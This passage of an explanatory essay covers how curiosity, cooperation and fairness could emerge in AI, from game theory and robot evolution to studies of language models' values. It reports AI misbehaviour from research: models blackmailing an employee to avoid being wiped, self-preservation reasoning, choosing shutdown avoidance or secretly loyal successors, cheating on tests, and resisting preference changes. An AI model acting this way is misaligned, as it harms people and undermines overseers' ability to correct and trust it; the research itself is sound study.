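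In a second game, players could abandon one goal for a better one. People tended to persist for too long, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted far more, abandoning its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people in both games, though the second game's data were public and may have been included in its training. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to how the latest ones would behave. But they show that a model can learn from a vast amount of human writing without acquiring the human tendency to explore.

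### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence so far of playful behaviour in AI. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and no task. Thirteen separate agents each spent 30 hours there. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its memory of the session, except for what it had written in its files. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue.

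The agents built towers, climbed hills and drew pictures with the cubes. One bowled with the rock, and another made a different figure in each of 25 sessions in a row. Many of these activities, such as hopping around a circle of cubes without touching the ground, had rules that the agents had made up. When one agent noticed that its juggling record was not genuine, it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

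This behaviour also helped the agents learn. Afterwards, 8 of the 13 built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with 2 of 13 agents that had never been on the island. Six discovered that a block goes much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. When the researchers deleted this discovery from one agent's files, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the island's highest point, up from 60 seconds. But the agents also recorded false conclusions. One wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, and never reached a raised platform.

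The agents' instructions said that they were naturally curious and easily bored. A personality that researchers write into a prompt is no better evidence of an emergent value than a reward written in by engineers, but the instructions can't fully explain what the agents did. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that description and saw no clear difference in the range of things they did. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the description and did far less. Something about the models or the software that ran them must matter too.

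The island also encouraged play. It had objects to stack and throw but no work to do, and a program kept prompting agents to continue, which made it harder to stay idle. Some still rested by replying with a single full stop.

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and they learned things there that helped them later. This is good evidence that the agents learned from their actions, but it doesn't explain why they chose those actions. Bowling, basketball and spelling out one's name are human pastimes, so a model that had read about them might start by imitating people and only then discover something new about the blocks.

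## Values that follow from dealing with others

Fairness, gratitude and loyalty concern how an agent treats others, so unlike curiosity, they could not help an agent that never met anyone. Helping usually puts the helper at some disadvantage, so a process that favours whatever does best for itself should eliminate helping unless the helper somehow benefits in return. Biologists and economists have worked out when this happens. They mostly measure success in offspring, but much of their arithmetic doesn't depend on genes, so it is also relevant to machines that people copy and train.

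### When helping pays

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) begins with a problem about animals that can help others at some loss to themselves. A population in which everyone helps does better than one in which nobody does. But in any mixed population, animals that never help do better than those that do, because they receive help without giving any. They become more common until no helpers are left.

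Helping can evolve between relatives even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction. The biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, *c* is the number the helper loses, and *r* is relatedness, the probability that the two animals share a gene by descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If the helper loses one offspring and the relative gains three, *rb* is 1.5 for a sibling, so selection favours helping. For a cousin it is only 0.375, so selection works against it.

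Unrelated animals can gain from helping if they are likely to meet again. Suppose there is a probability *w* of another meeting after each one, so that a pair meets 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. A player of "tit-for-tat" helps the first time and afterwards copies whatever its partner did last. Two such players each gain *b* − *c* at every meeting. A cheat gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing after that. Cheating therefore fails among tit-for-tat players if

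```
(b − c) / (1 − w)  >  b,     which simplifies to     w > c/b
```

With the same costs and benefits and *w* = 1/2, the tit-for-tat player earns 4 on average and the cheat earns 3.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even when the same agents don't meet repeatedly. Suppose helping gives the recipient *b* = 3 and takes *c* = 1 from the helper. Helpers turn away anyone they know to be a cheat, and they know a stranger's record with probability *q*. Among helpers, a helper gains *b* − *c* = 2, while a cheat gains *b*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 1/2, the cheat gains only 1.5. Nowak thinks only humans use reputation in its full complexity, because gossip needs language.

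His other two rules concern populations with unevenly spread helpers. Helpers can survive in a network by forming clusters, and groups of helpers can grow and split faster than groups of cheats.

| Mechanism | Condition | If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | *r* > *c/b* | Siblings help each other, cousins don't |
| Repeated meetings | *w* > *c/b* | The chance of meeting again must exceed 1 in 3 |
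| Reputation | *q* > *c/b* | The chance of knowing a stranger's record must exceed 1 in 3 |
| Network with *k* neighbours each, on average | *b/c* > *k* | Each must have fewer than 3 neighbours |
| *m* groups of at most *n* members | *b/c* > 1 + *n/m* | Groups of 10 need at least 6 groups |

Kinship would favour giving without expecting anything back, but only to relatives. Repeated meetings would favour something like gratitude and resentment, since an agent that reciprocates has to treat others as they treated it. Reputation would favour caring about what others think. An agent that met only one of these conditions might acquire only the corresponding part of human morality.

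### Robots that share food

Researchers can rarely measure *b* and *c* in living animals, so Hamilton's rule is hard to test precisely. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested it on simulated robots. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food towards a white wall. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the 33 connections in its network. The network steered the robot and determined whether it kept the reward for a food item or split it equally among the other seven. The genes started with random values. Over 500 generations, robots that collected more reward left more offspring.

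The researchers cloned some robots to create five levels of relatedness, from groups of unrelated robots to groups of eight identical ones. They combined these with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations. Robots came to share most of their food whenever relatedness (*r*) was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit (*c/b*), and hardly any whenever it was smaller. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and the genes interacted, contrary to the assumptions of Hamilton's original version.

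When relatedness *r* exactly equalled *c/b*, sharing made no difference to a robot's genetic success, and the populations diverged through genetic drift. Their levels of sharing varied more than ten times as much as in the other treatments. This experiment comes close to rerunning evolution. Populations converged on sharing when *r* was high enough, but when *r* equalled *c/b*, how much they shared was an accident of drift.

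The researchers fixed the costs and benefits, which are seldom so separate in nature. The robots also faced only one choice, so their sharing was too narrow to count as a value. But the experiment shows that selection can make robots generous even when they can't recognise relatives or remember who has shared with them.

Being paired with a clone matters even more when robots have no memory. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots that could perceive their surroundings but not remember the past evolved in pairs. Those that always worked with a clone evolved to help often. Those with random, unrelated partners evolved to forage well but actively avoided helping, so they helped less often than chance would produce.

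### Reciprocity on harsh terms

Either tit-for-tat or cheating can persist once it is common. A lone tit-for-tat player among cheats helps at every first meeting and never gets any help back. If help benefits the receiver three times as much as it sets back the giver (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) and the chance of meeting again is 50%, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than half the population already plays it. If the chance of meeting again is 90%, just over one in eighteen is enough. Two populations under identical conditions could therefore end up with all tit-for-tat players in one and all cheats in the other, because they started with different proportions of each.

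Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly, because one accidental failure to help can lead to a long run of retaliation. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a failure with probability 1 − *c/b*, which is two times in three with these numbers. Another successful strategy repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise switches. Selection can therefore favour some forgiveness, at least among players who sometimes make mistakes.

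Agents can keep exchanging favours on unfair terms. Suppose that with each favour the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Ana helps Ben every day, Ben helps Ana every second day, and each would stop for good if the other did any less. On average, Ana gains 0.5 a day and Ben gains 2.5. If Ana refuses to go on, she gets nothing, so she does better to accept, provided they are likely to keep meeting. Game theorists have proved that threats like these can sustain almost any division of the gains that leaves both sides better off than not cooperating. Agents that meet often and remember each other may therefore converge on something like returning favours, but not necessarily on the same rate of exchange.

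### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether evolution would favour equal shares in a simple bargain. Two players each demand a share of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In a version with three types of player, modest players always ask for 1/3, fair players for 1/2 and greedy players for 2/3. Players meet at random, and each type becomes more common in proportion to how much cake it gets.

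A modest player always gets 1/3. A fair player gets 1/2, except against a greedy player, when it gets nothing, so fair players do better on average than modest ones as long as fewer than a third of players are greedy. A greedy player gets 2/3 against a modest player and nothing against anyone else, so greedy players do better on average than modest ones only when more than half of players are modest. The table shows where four starting populations settle.

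| Modest | Fair | Greedy | Final population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | All fair |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | All fair |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | Half modest, half greedy |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | Half modest, half greedy |

In the second population, the greedy majority mostly meet each other and get little, so their numbers fall until they are rare enough for fair players to take over. In the last, greedy players have so many modest ones to exploit that they multiply faster than the fair players from the start.

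The unequal outcome wastes a third of the cake on average, but it is stable. Modest and greedy players both average 1/3, while a fair newcomer averages only 1/4, because it gets 1/2 from the modest half of the population and nothing from the greedy half. If players can make other demands, there are more such traps. In one, two-thirds of the population ask for 40% and the rest ask for 60%.

Skyrms found that the trap disappears if players meet their own type slightly more often than chance. Suppose players are matched with their own type in 20% of meetings and with a random player in the rest. Greedy players now meet each other more often, so the unequal population settles at 62.5% modest and 37.5% greedy, with both types still averaging 1/3. A rare fair player gets 1/2 in the matched meetings and in 62.5% of the random ones, which averages 0.35. This is slightly more than 1/3, so fairness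 spreads. In this version of the game, the unequal outcome stops being stable once more than a sixth of meetings are matched this way.

But players don't always meet others who use the same strategy. A greedy player would do best to avoid other greedy players and look for modest ones. Visible differences can also make inequality more stable. Suppose everyone is either green or blue, and greens demand 2/3 of the cake from blues while blues ask greens for 1/3. No cake goes to waste, and a blue who asks a green for half gets nothing. Players may split equally with others of their own colour, but that does nothing to end the inequality between the colours.

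The result also depends on how demands pass from parents to offspring. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) objects that the result is very different once one considers the genes behind each disposition. If two copies of one gene variant made an individual modest, two copies of another made it greedy, and one of each made it fair, a quarter of the children of two fair parents would be modest and a quarter greedy, so the population could never become entirely fair. The objection is weaker where children or learners copy behaviour directly.

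Skyrms called his result "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of the human concept of justice, which seems about right. Equal division has an advantage that doesn't depend on being human, because half is the most that two identical players can both demand without exceeding the total. Whether a population reaches equal division depends on the mix of strategies it starts with and on who meets whom.

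### Punishment can support any rule

Punishment makes many more outcomes stable. Boyd and Richerson (1992) state this conclusion in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

Suppose ten people have a rule that costs each of them 2 to follow. Whenever someone breaks it, each of the other nine spends 0.5 to impose a fine of 1. A rule-breaker saves 2 and loses 9, so everyone obeys. The calculation is the same whether the rule is to share meat or never to eat eggs, because it depends on most people punishing, not on whether the rule does anyone any good. If only one of the ten punished, breaking the rule would cost 1 and following it 2, so the others would still break it and the punisher would spend money for nothing. A group without the rule is therefore stable too.

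It is harder to explain why anyone punishes. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing cheats provides a public good, so people who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. One answer is to fine those who fail to punish. Someone who didn't punish would then save 0.5 but lose 8 in fines, 1 for each other member of the group except the original offender. But someone has to impose those fines too. The temptation to leave this to others shrinks as breaches get rarer, and a mild tendency to copy the majority might then be enough to sustain punishment.

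A society of machines that could fine or exclude one another might therefore end up enforcing norms that people would find pointless or cruel.

### Partly Kantian preferences

So far, selection has acted on fixed habits, such as demanding half. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let it act on preferences instead. Individuals understand their situation and choose what they prefer, and those whose choices bring more success leave more descendants. Alger and Weibull wanted to know which preferences would survive. They placed almost no restriction on what individuals could care about, and the mathematics led to this:

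```
u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × w(x, y)  +  κ × w(x, x)

u = how much the individual likes the outcome
x = its own action          y = the other's action
w = its own success         κ = its degree of morality, from 0 to 1
```

Alger and Weibull use the name *Homo moralis* for an individual whose motives combine two parts. The first is ordinary self-interest. The second is the success the individual would have if the other individual did the same, which resembles Immanuel Kant's test of asking whether one could want everyone to act on the same principle. They proved that the stable degree of morality, meaning the weight on the second part, equals the probability that a rare type meets its own type. This probability plays the role of relatedness, *r*.

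If helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3, it lowers the first part by 1 and raises the second by 2. *Homo moralis* therefore helps if 2*κ* is greater than 1 − *κ*, which means *κ* > 1/3. If *κ* equals *r*, this is Hamilton's rule again.

In the proof, a rare mutant that does *z* while everyone else does *x* meets its own kind with probability *r*, so its average success is (1 − *r*) × *w*(*z*, *x*) + *r* × *w*(*z*, *z*). *Homo moralis* with *κ* = *r* maximises this same quantity, so any mutant that acts differently does worse.

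*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) uses the stag hunt to show how Kantian preferences differ from altruism. Two hunters each choose between hunting a hare, worth 1, which one hunter can catch alone, and a stag, worth, say, 3 to each, which they can catch only together. If the other hunter goes for a hare, an altruist does too, because chasing the stag alone would help nobody. *Homo moralis* with *κ* = 1/2 goes for the stag, since half of 3 is more than 1. A population of altruists can therefore get stuck hunting hares when hunters with *κ* = 1/2 would not.

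The theorem has demanding assumptions. It assumes a very large population whose members interact in pairs, with both partners facing the same options and payoffs. Nobody can see a partner's preferences, but everyone responds as well as possible to the mix of preferences in the population. Options and payoffs vary continuously. If partners meet entirely at random, *r* is zero and the theorem implies that evolution favours plain selfishness. Alger and Weibull think meetings are often not entirely random, because people tend to deal with neighbours, relatives and others who learned their values from the same source.

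Which preferences selection favours depends heavily on whether others can see them. Alger gives the example of two people fishing in one lake, where each person's catch reduces the other's. If both care only about their own success, each scores 16. If one also wants the other to do badly, and the other can see this, the spiteful one fishes harder and the other holds back, so they score about 16.02 and 14.98. Spite can therefore spread, although two spiteful people score only about 14.8 each. Where people gain from each other's effort, as in whale hunting, selection favours altruism instead when preferences are visible. The way agents make a living can thus determine whether selection makes them kind or spiteful.

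### Cooperating only while it pays

Cooperative behaviour is weak evidence of a cooperative value. The philosophers Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) argued in a review of Skyrms's book that demanding half of the cake has nothing specifically to do with ethics. Skyrms's own opening analogy, the sex ratio, supports them. Many species produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters because members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. Selection balances the numbers without any parent caring about balance, and it could equalise shares of cake in the same way.

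An agent that can plan might cooperate only as a means to its other goals. It differs from an agent that values keeping its word when cooperation no longer benefits it, for instance at a meeting that both sides know is their last. The calculating agent cheats then, because its partner can't retaliate. If the partner expects this, it has no reason to cooperate at the meeting before, and cooperation can unravel all the way back to the first meeting. An agent that values keeping its word would still help at the last meeting. The two agents can also behave differently when cheating would stay secret or when the partner is too weak to retaliate.

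Selection might still produce the value as well as the behaviour. Like the maze agent's liking for keys, a liking for helping reduces the need to plan if helping nearly always benefits the helper. Alger adds that preferences, unlike fixed habits, guide individuals even in completely new situations. A liking for helping that arose among neighbours could therefore extend to a stranger who will never return the help.

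In her theory, *Homo moralis* with a high enough *κ* also helps at a last meeting, when it can expect nothing in return. It gives weight to what would happen if both did the same, and that weight doesn't depend on the future. But it isn't compassionate, since its formula includes only its own success, real or imagined.

### Which conditions AI training meets

Thousands of copies of one model can work at the same time, often with each other. The copies are identical, like the robots in the groups of eight, but relatedness favours helping only if the process that selects agents counts the benefit to the copy being helped. Suppose one copy can give up 1 point so that another gains 3. An evolutionary search that keeps or discards whole models by their total score favours the model that helps, because its total rises by 2. Reinforcement learning usually scores each copy's actions by that copy's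 own points, so helping counts as a loss of 1 and is discouraged, even though both copies use the same neural network.

Developers can change this by rewarding every agent for the sum of all the agents' points. An agent that loses 1 point to give another agent 3 then gains 2 overall. Natural selection has no such shortcut. The drawback of a shared score is that an agent trained only with partners who share it has little reason to learn to protect itself from those who don't.

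Repeated meetings matter only to agents that can remember them. A language model can read what its partner did earlier in the same task, but it usually starts a new conversation without that record unless developers have given it files or some other memory. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated agents in networks and found that direct reciprocity won when memory was unlimited. When memory was flawed, strategies based on reputation took over, and the best of them relied on information from mutual acquaintances. Shared records of past conduct could provide AI agents with similar information, so reputation may matter more for cooperation among them than personal memory.

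Selection also continues after a habit has evolved, so the habit tends to disappear from an animal population if it stops helping animals survive and reproduce. A model keeps its tendencies once training ends, and may go on cooperating in situations where cooperation no longer benefits it.

### Agents that have never read anything

The cleanest evidence on whether training can produce cooperation comes from agents that have never seen human text. Engineers have known for decades that two such agents, each learning to increase its own score, tend to defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

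Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that learning agents came to cooperate with each other, without being rewarded for cooperation, when they played a mix of opponents. The agents were networks that read the history of a game and choose the next move. In games of 100 rounds, each agent played another learning agent half the time and a simple program with a randomly chosen strategy the other half, without being told which.

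Both the variety and the uncertainty were necessary. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers either removed the simple programs or told the agents who their opponent was.

The researchers then studied the steps of this process separately. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to work out an opponent's strategy within a game and adapt to it. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the first agent's tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both gradually became cooperative.

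This is good evidence that optimisation alone can produce cooperation when partners are varied and the agent has to learn who they are. The cooperation has little to do with goodwill, however, because these agents learned to give the best response to each opponent, and the best response to a partner who always cooperates is to exploit it. The researchers also chose networks too small to take much advantage of the fixed end at round 100, so a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

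Other engineers build reciprocity into their agents. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (2026)* describes agents that learn both cooperative and adversarial strategies and can then use them to get others to cooperate. It also reviews a 2018 method that extends tit-for-tat to more complicated games by switching between cooperative and adversarial behaviour. Such systems show that reciprocity works among machines, but they can't show that machines would discover it themselves.

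### Models that have read about cooperation

Language models have already learned a great deal about these games before they play them. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They were "nice" in the technical sense that they didn't defect first, they retaliated when provoked, and they were generous. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models adjusted within a few rounds.

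Decades of writing about the game recommend these qualities, so the tournament can't show whether a model worked them out or remembered them. It does suggest that models start with a cooperative leaning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether that leaning survives training that rewards each player only for its own points. They further trained several openly available models on three games. To make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise, they removed its name and called the two moves A and B.

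Another game involves dividing things that the players value differently. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to Ana and 1 each to Ben, and ten books, worth 1 each to Ana and 10 each to Ben. Each player says how many hats and books they want, and if together they ask for more than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.

| | Ben asks for the books | Ben asks for everything |
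|---|---|---|
| **Ana asks for the hats** | Both get 100 | Ana gets 50, Ben gets 105 |
| **Ana asks for everything** | Ana gets 105, Ben gets 50 | Both get 55 |

Asking for everything always earns a player 5 more, but if both players do it, they lose nearly half of what they could have had. In all three games, ordinary reinforcement learning drove the models' scores to the level that greedy play produces. The trained models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that lacked this training and was too trusting. Piche and colleagues describe basic training of this kind as an agent playing the latest version of itself, so being nearly identical does not seem to have stopped the models from playing greedily against each other.

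In one experiment, agents that had read nothing learned to cooperate, while in the other, models with a cooperative leaning lost it. This doesn't establish that what a model has read matters less than how people reward it, because the games, networks and opponents all differed, and neither experiment gave language models the varied mixture of opponents that made the simpler agents cooperate.

Piche and colleagues restored cooperation with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training strengthens a move if it helped the agent. The new method adds a second term, which strengthens moves that help the other player if the agent has recently been doing well and weakens them if the agent has been doing badly. Models trained this way cooperated, punished greedy partners and resisted exploitation even when the partner kept learning.

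The extra term depends on how the game has gone so far, so with enough weight it could train a model to return a favour even in the last round, when acting selfishly would earn more. That behaviour would be closer to gratitude than to calculation, although it would come from a term the researchers added.

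## What language models take from human writing

The language models that played the prisoner's dilemma tended to cooperate before anyone rewarded them for scoring points. They had no parents, childhood or hunting partners, so this tendency must have come from the text they learned from or from the training that turned them into assistants. It isn't obvious how learning to predict text could give a program any preference.

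A language model learns to represent what people want because this helps it predict what they write and do. If a novel reaches the words "The nurse found a roll of banknotes in the dead man's coat and", the model will predict the next words better if it has picked up from earlier chapters whether the nurse is honest or desperate for money. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using the example of a frustrated customer, who words a reply differently from a satisfied one.

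After pretraining alone, none of these wants is one of the model's own values, because none lasts beyond the passage in which it appears. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training draws out and refines one character, the Assistant. On their account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

Suppose a model answers as an honest adviser 30% of the time, a salesman 50% and a con artist 20%, and that these characters give frank answers 90%, 20% and 10% of the time. If training worked like Bayes' rule, strengthening one frank answer would raise the adviser's probability to 69%, and strengthening a second would raise it to 92%. Real training adjusts billions of numbers and keeps no list of characters, but the example shows how rewarding frankness could also make a model more likely to return a lost wallet.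 Nobody trained it to do that, but honest people in books both speak frankly and return wallets. If the same character appears in nearly every conversation, its preferences guide choices across many situations, so they count as values.

### Knowing, voicing and acting

A model knows a value if it can predict what someone who holds that value would do. It voices the value if it expresses the value when speaking as itself. It acts on the value if its choices are consistent with the value, including when nobody has mentioned values. A model might explain well why an Au villager would refuse a generous gift without voicing that reluctance itself. It might also voice a value without acting on it, for example by praising honesty and then faking a test result.

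A language model trained on human text will almost certainly know about many human values. Only its actions can show that a value guides its choices, and most experiments measure something closer to whether the model knows about the value or claims to hold it.

### Four models that read different things about AI

Most researchers start with a finished model, so they can't change the text it was first trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by other language models, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. The AIs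 in these documents misbehaved in one model's set and behaved well in the other's.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and two possible actions, one of which would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for instance by avoiding shutdown. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the extra documents covered the situations they described. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that served the AI against its developers' wishes.

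| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to the textbook questions, while documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not. Random answers would be misaligned half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may partly reflect small models choosing nearly at random. Timing also mattered. When the researchers saved the documents about misbehaving AI for the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action on 74% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook ones.

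The filtered model gives the best evidence about the effect of real human writing, since the other changes used artificial documents. Its lower score suggests that ordinary human writing about AI makes models choose worse. But the filter crudely removed any document that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, including much ordinary science and software writing, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. The two models' training data therefore differed in more than what it said about AI.

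Filtering also helped much less than adding good examples. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in such situations.

All four models went through the same later training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the differences between them but didn't remove them. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra text about misbehaving AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read the ordinary amount. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Models that read the documents late didn't show this improvement and still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time. Further training on programming and multiple-choice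 questions left all the rates roughly unchanged.

The experiment shows that what a model reads about AI changes which action it picks for an AI, but it can't show that the model would take that action. Choosing between two letters requires no plan and has no consequences. A model could choose the misaligned action only because it expects AIs to behave that way, which would reflect knowledge of a stereotype more than a value. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind and didn't use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which developers now use heavily.

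### From multiple choice to real tasks

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether the effect reaches behaviour. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and gave a third neither set. All three copies then went through training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

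The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller. In conversation, the two copies that had read the extra documents mostly scored about the same, and both matched or beat the third. The copy that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the copy that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Average scores did not differ significantly when the copies worked as agents, for example on programming problems they could pass only by cheating.

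Documents about AI misbehaviour may make a model more alert to the issue, however the stories end, or they may just make it better at recognising a test. OpenAI adds that there may have been too few documents. Even so, the result is relevant to the main weakness of the earlier experiment, because the effect was clearest where the test most resembled the documents.

### Blackmail and science fiction

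Anthropic thinks science fiction helped to produce one of the best-known cases of bad behaviour by an AI. In a test the company published in 2025, a model handling a firm's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that the same employee is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the plan.

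Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly blame a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and so hadn't taught the model how to behave when it had tools and a task of its own. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction.

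The researchers have two main pieces of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied better behaviour to a particular character, though the model still misbehaved often under its own name. The researchers also trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs, none specifically about blackmail, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

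This is good evidence that stories can change what a model does, but weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for headaches. A direct test would be to remove the science fiction from the pretraining data and repeat the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to this test, but it was small and only answered multiple-choice questions.

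The reasoning that models wrote during the test suggests another cause. One model wrote that its goal was to serve American interests and that being shut down would end its ability to do so. This is Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, applied to a particular job. The model could have worked it out during the test or learned it from human writing, where the argument has appeared for years.

Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effects in OpenAI's experiment faded except on multiple-choice questions. One important difference is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the stories also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming. Anthropic's documents also described one character at length, while those in OpenAI's experiment showed many different AIs in particular situations.

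Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model to voice values and reasons changed its behaviour more than training it on examples of good conduct alone. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice worked equally well with far less text.

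The models still didn't fully identify with the character. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

These experiments all concern how an AI should behave. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values of every kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders.

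Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a loop like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*, to allow for wavering, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the choices:

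```
P(x chosen over y) = Φ[ (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ]

Φ = the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point
```

If *x* has an average value of 1 and *y* an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.7, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such numbers predicted choices the researchers had held back.

Some of these preferences look human. Given a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum later, GPT-4o discounted the delay along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. On such a curve, a sum *t* months away might be worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.2*t*. Then $1,100 next month is worth only $917, so $1,000 today looks better. But $1,100 in thirteen months is worth $306 and $1,000 in twelve months is worth $294, so waiting the extra month looks better. Someone with these preferences will plan to be patient and then change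 their mind. A constant monthly discount rate never produces such reversals, so models more likely picked up this quirk from people than developed it because it was useful. However, uncertainty about whether a promised payment will arrive can produce a similar curve.

Other preferences were more disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also objected more to changes in their preferences, although they tended to dislike gaining power by coercion.

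Larger models from different developers had more similar rankings than smaller ones did. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the similarity has a single origin, like a trait that species inherit from a common ancestor.

A model that ranks options consistently doesn't necessarily act on that ranking. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option just over 60% of the time. That is too often to be chance if there are many paintings, but the ranking doesn't explain the other choices.

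### No preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, think much of this is an artefact of how researchers ask the questions. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. In a mock hiring task, asking the models to explain themselves before rating cover letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), on models' taste in films, also warns that switching the order of options makes answers less consistent.

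They also repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o, but allowed it to answer "No preference". It gave that answer for every pair of countries.

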